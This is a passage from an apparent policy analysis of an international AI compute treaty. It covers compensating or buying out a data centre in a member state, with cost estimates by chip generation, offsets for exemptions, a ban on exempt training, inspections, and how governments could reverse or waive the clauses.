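The parties could also refuse the request and pay for the firm's losses. Scher and colleagues note that the US government may take private property for public use if it pays appropriate compensation, a power that could help it centralise chips at home. But the site is in C, so the treaty would have to create a duty to pay.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes how governments could buy data centres after a market crash, when owners might sell at a steep discount, and run them as a public cloud. It warns government bidders not to push up the price. Under a treaty, the buyer could run existing models on the site for researchers and public services in C. This would partly address C's complaint, since C would keep the jobs and the computing power.

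The site's price depends on its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, so the site would need about 100 megawatts. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips at about 120 kilowatts. In Saudi Arabia, the company HUMAIN plans to add about 27,000 chips from the latest two generations, using up to 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that building typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn puts the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt for the newest chips, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

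| 100,000 chips of this type | Power | Rough cost of building the site |
|---|---|---|
| H100, as in the scenario | 100 megawatts | $4.4 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 generation | 167 megawatts | $7.3 billion |
| Latest two generations | 311 megawatts | $14.6 billion |

The newer chips are also much faster, so the lower rows describe far more computing power than the scenario assumes. The parties could reduce the purchase price by letting the site run existing models for two years before buying it. Foxconn's figures imply that a site loses about a sixth of its original value each year, so it would then cost roughly a third less than a new one.

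Compensation would be cheaper than a purchase if the firm kept the site. In an earlier model that Epoch AI built on, owning and running a 100-megawatt site with H100s costs $10.8 million per megawatt a year, or about $1.1 billion for the whole site. If the firm had expected to earn just that much, and serving existing models brought in 70% of it, the firm would lose $324 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, five years of these losses would be worth about $1.2 billion today.

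The blog Continuations argues that companies would gain from a negotiated pause because their revenue would catch up with their spending. This is more convincing for AI developers, who could stop paying for ever larger training runs, than for firms that rent out chips for those runs.

About 3.6 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, 36 times as many as in the scenario. Compensating all their owners on the same terms would cost about $44 billion, and buying all the sites at the price of new ones would cost about $160 billion. These figures are very rough, and the stock has grown since. But rich governments could pay these sums if they thought the danger was serious.

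Firms might build data centres to collect compensation, so the parties would have to exclude anything built after a cutoff date that falls before the negotiations became public. They would also have to decide who had lost money. *After the AI Crash* gives the example of an $8 billion data centre for Anthropic, which two infrastructure companies are building with financing from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and a guarantee from Google. The parties could stay out of disputes over who had lost money by making one payment per registered chip and letting the claimants divide it.

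Paying in instalments would also weaken C's threat. If the money stopped when C left the agreement, the firm would have a reason to lobby C to stay. C might also want a share to replace lost tax revenue.

### Letting the other parties offset an exemption

If the firm got an exemption, other members might want something in return. The US trade agreement with Bahrain provides a model. A country that raises a temporary trade barrier must offer the other compensation. If they cannot agree on it within 30 days, the other country may raise tariffs with a "substantially equivalent" effect, but only while the barrier lasts.

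An AI agreement could not copy the exchange over the *Mutsu*, because extra training runs for other members would add to the danger and break the cap. Members could instead suspend C's presumption of approval for new chips until the exemption ended, or charge C a yearly fee for each exempt chip.

It would be hard to measure whether an offset was equivalent to an exemption, since nobody knows the value of the risk an exemption adds. An offsetting right would also punish a state that was already threatening to leave, and it would make no sense to compensate a state and penalise it for the same site. The parties should compensate a state when they refuse it an exemption, and use offsets only when they grant one.

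### The clauses that do most of the work

The ban on exempt training, equal monitoring and compensation matter most of the eight clauses. This ranking is an inference from the scenario and the earlier cases, and no researcher has tested it. The ban prevents the creation of a dangerous new model, the one outcome that nobody could reverse. Equal monitoring makes the ban enforceable. Compensation removes the firm's strongest reason to ask for more.

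The caps, counts, deadlines and voting rules limit how large exemptions become, how long they last and who gets them. They would be enough for a treaty whose harms add up slowly. Without the ban on exempt training, however, the site in C could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours under these clauses, well before the first yearly review.

Under these three clauses, the firm could keep running approved models in pods linked by slow cables and receive about $1.2 billion in instalments. If C left the agreement, it would keep its data centre but lose the instalments and its supply of chips. It might still leave if it wanted a powerful model of its own, but in that case an exemption that forbade training would not have kept it in either.

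### Governments that write clauses can waive them

The governments that agree to these clauses could still waive them a year later. Finke expects that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States and China could agree to amend the draft treaty's text, and governments can drop their own rules quickly, as Washington did with the AI diffusion rule.

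Some of the clauses would be harder to reverse than that rule was. If members voted to allow training at the site in C, workers would still have to replace the cables between its 780 pods in view of the inspectors' cameras, which would give other members time to respond. A vote also could not bring back chips that inspectors had seen destroyed. The parties could go further and fit chips with locks that need several governments' consent to open. Finke discusses such proposals but assumes they are not available, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure controls on the chips themselves were at least two years away.

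A treaty also makes it harder for one government to grant waivers alone. BIS could exempt Samsung and SK Hynix without asking any other country. If country C wanted to exempt its own firm from the training limits, it would need the consent of governments that would bear the risk without sharing the profit.

These obstacles would do little if Washington and Beijing both wanted their own firms to train again, because the two governments could change the cables, amend the text and open the locks together. A compensation clause is most likely to help in that case, because firms already paid for their losses have less reason to press either government for a waiver.
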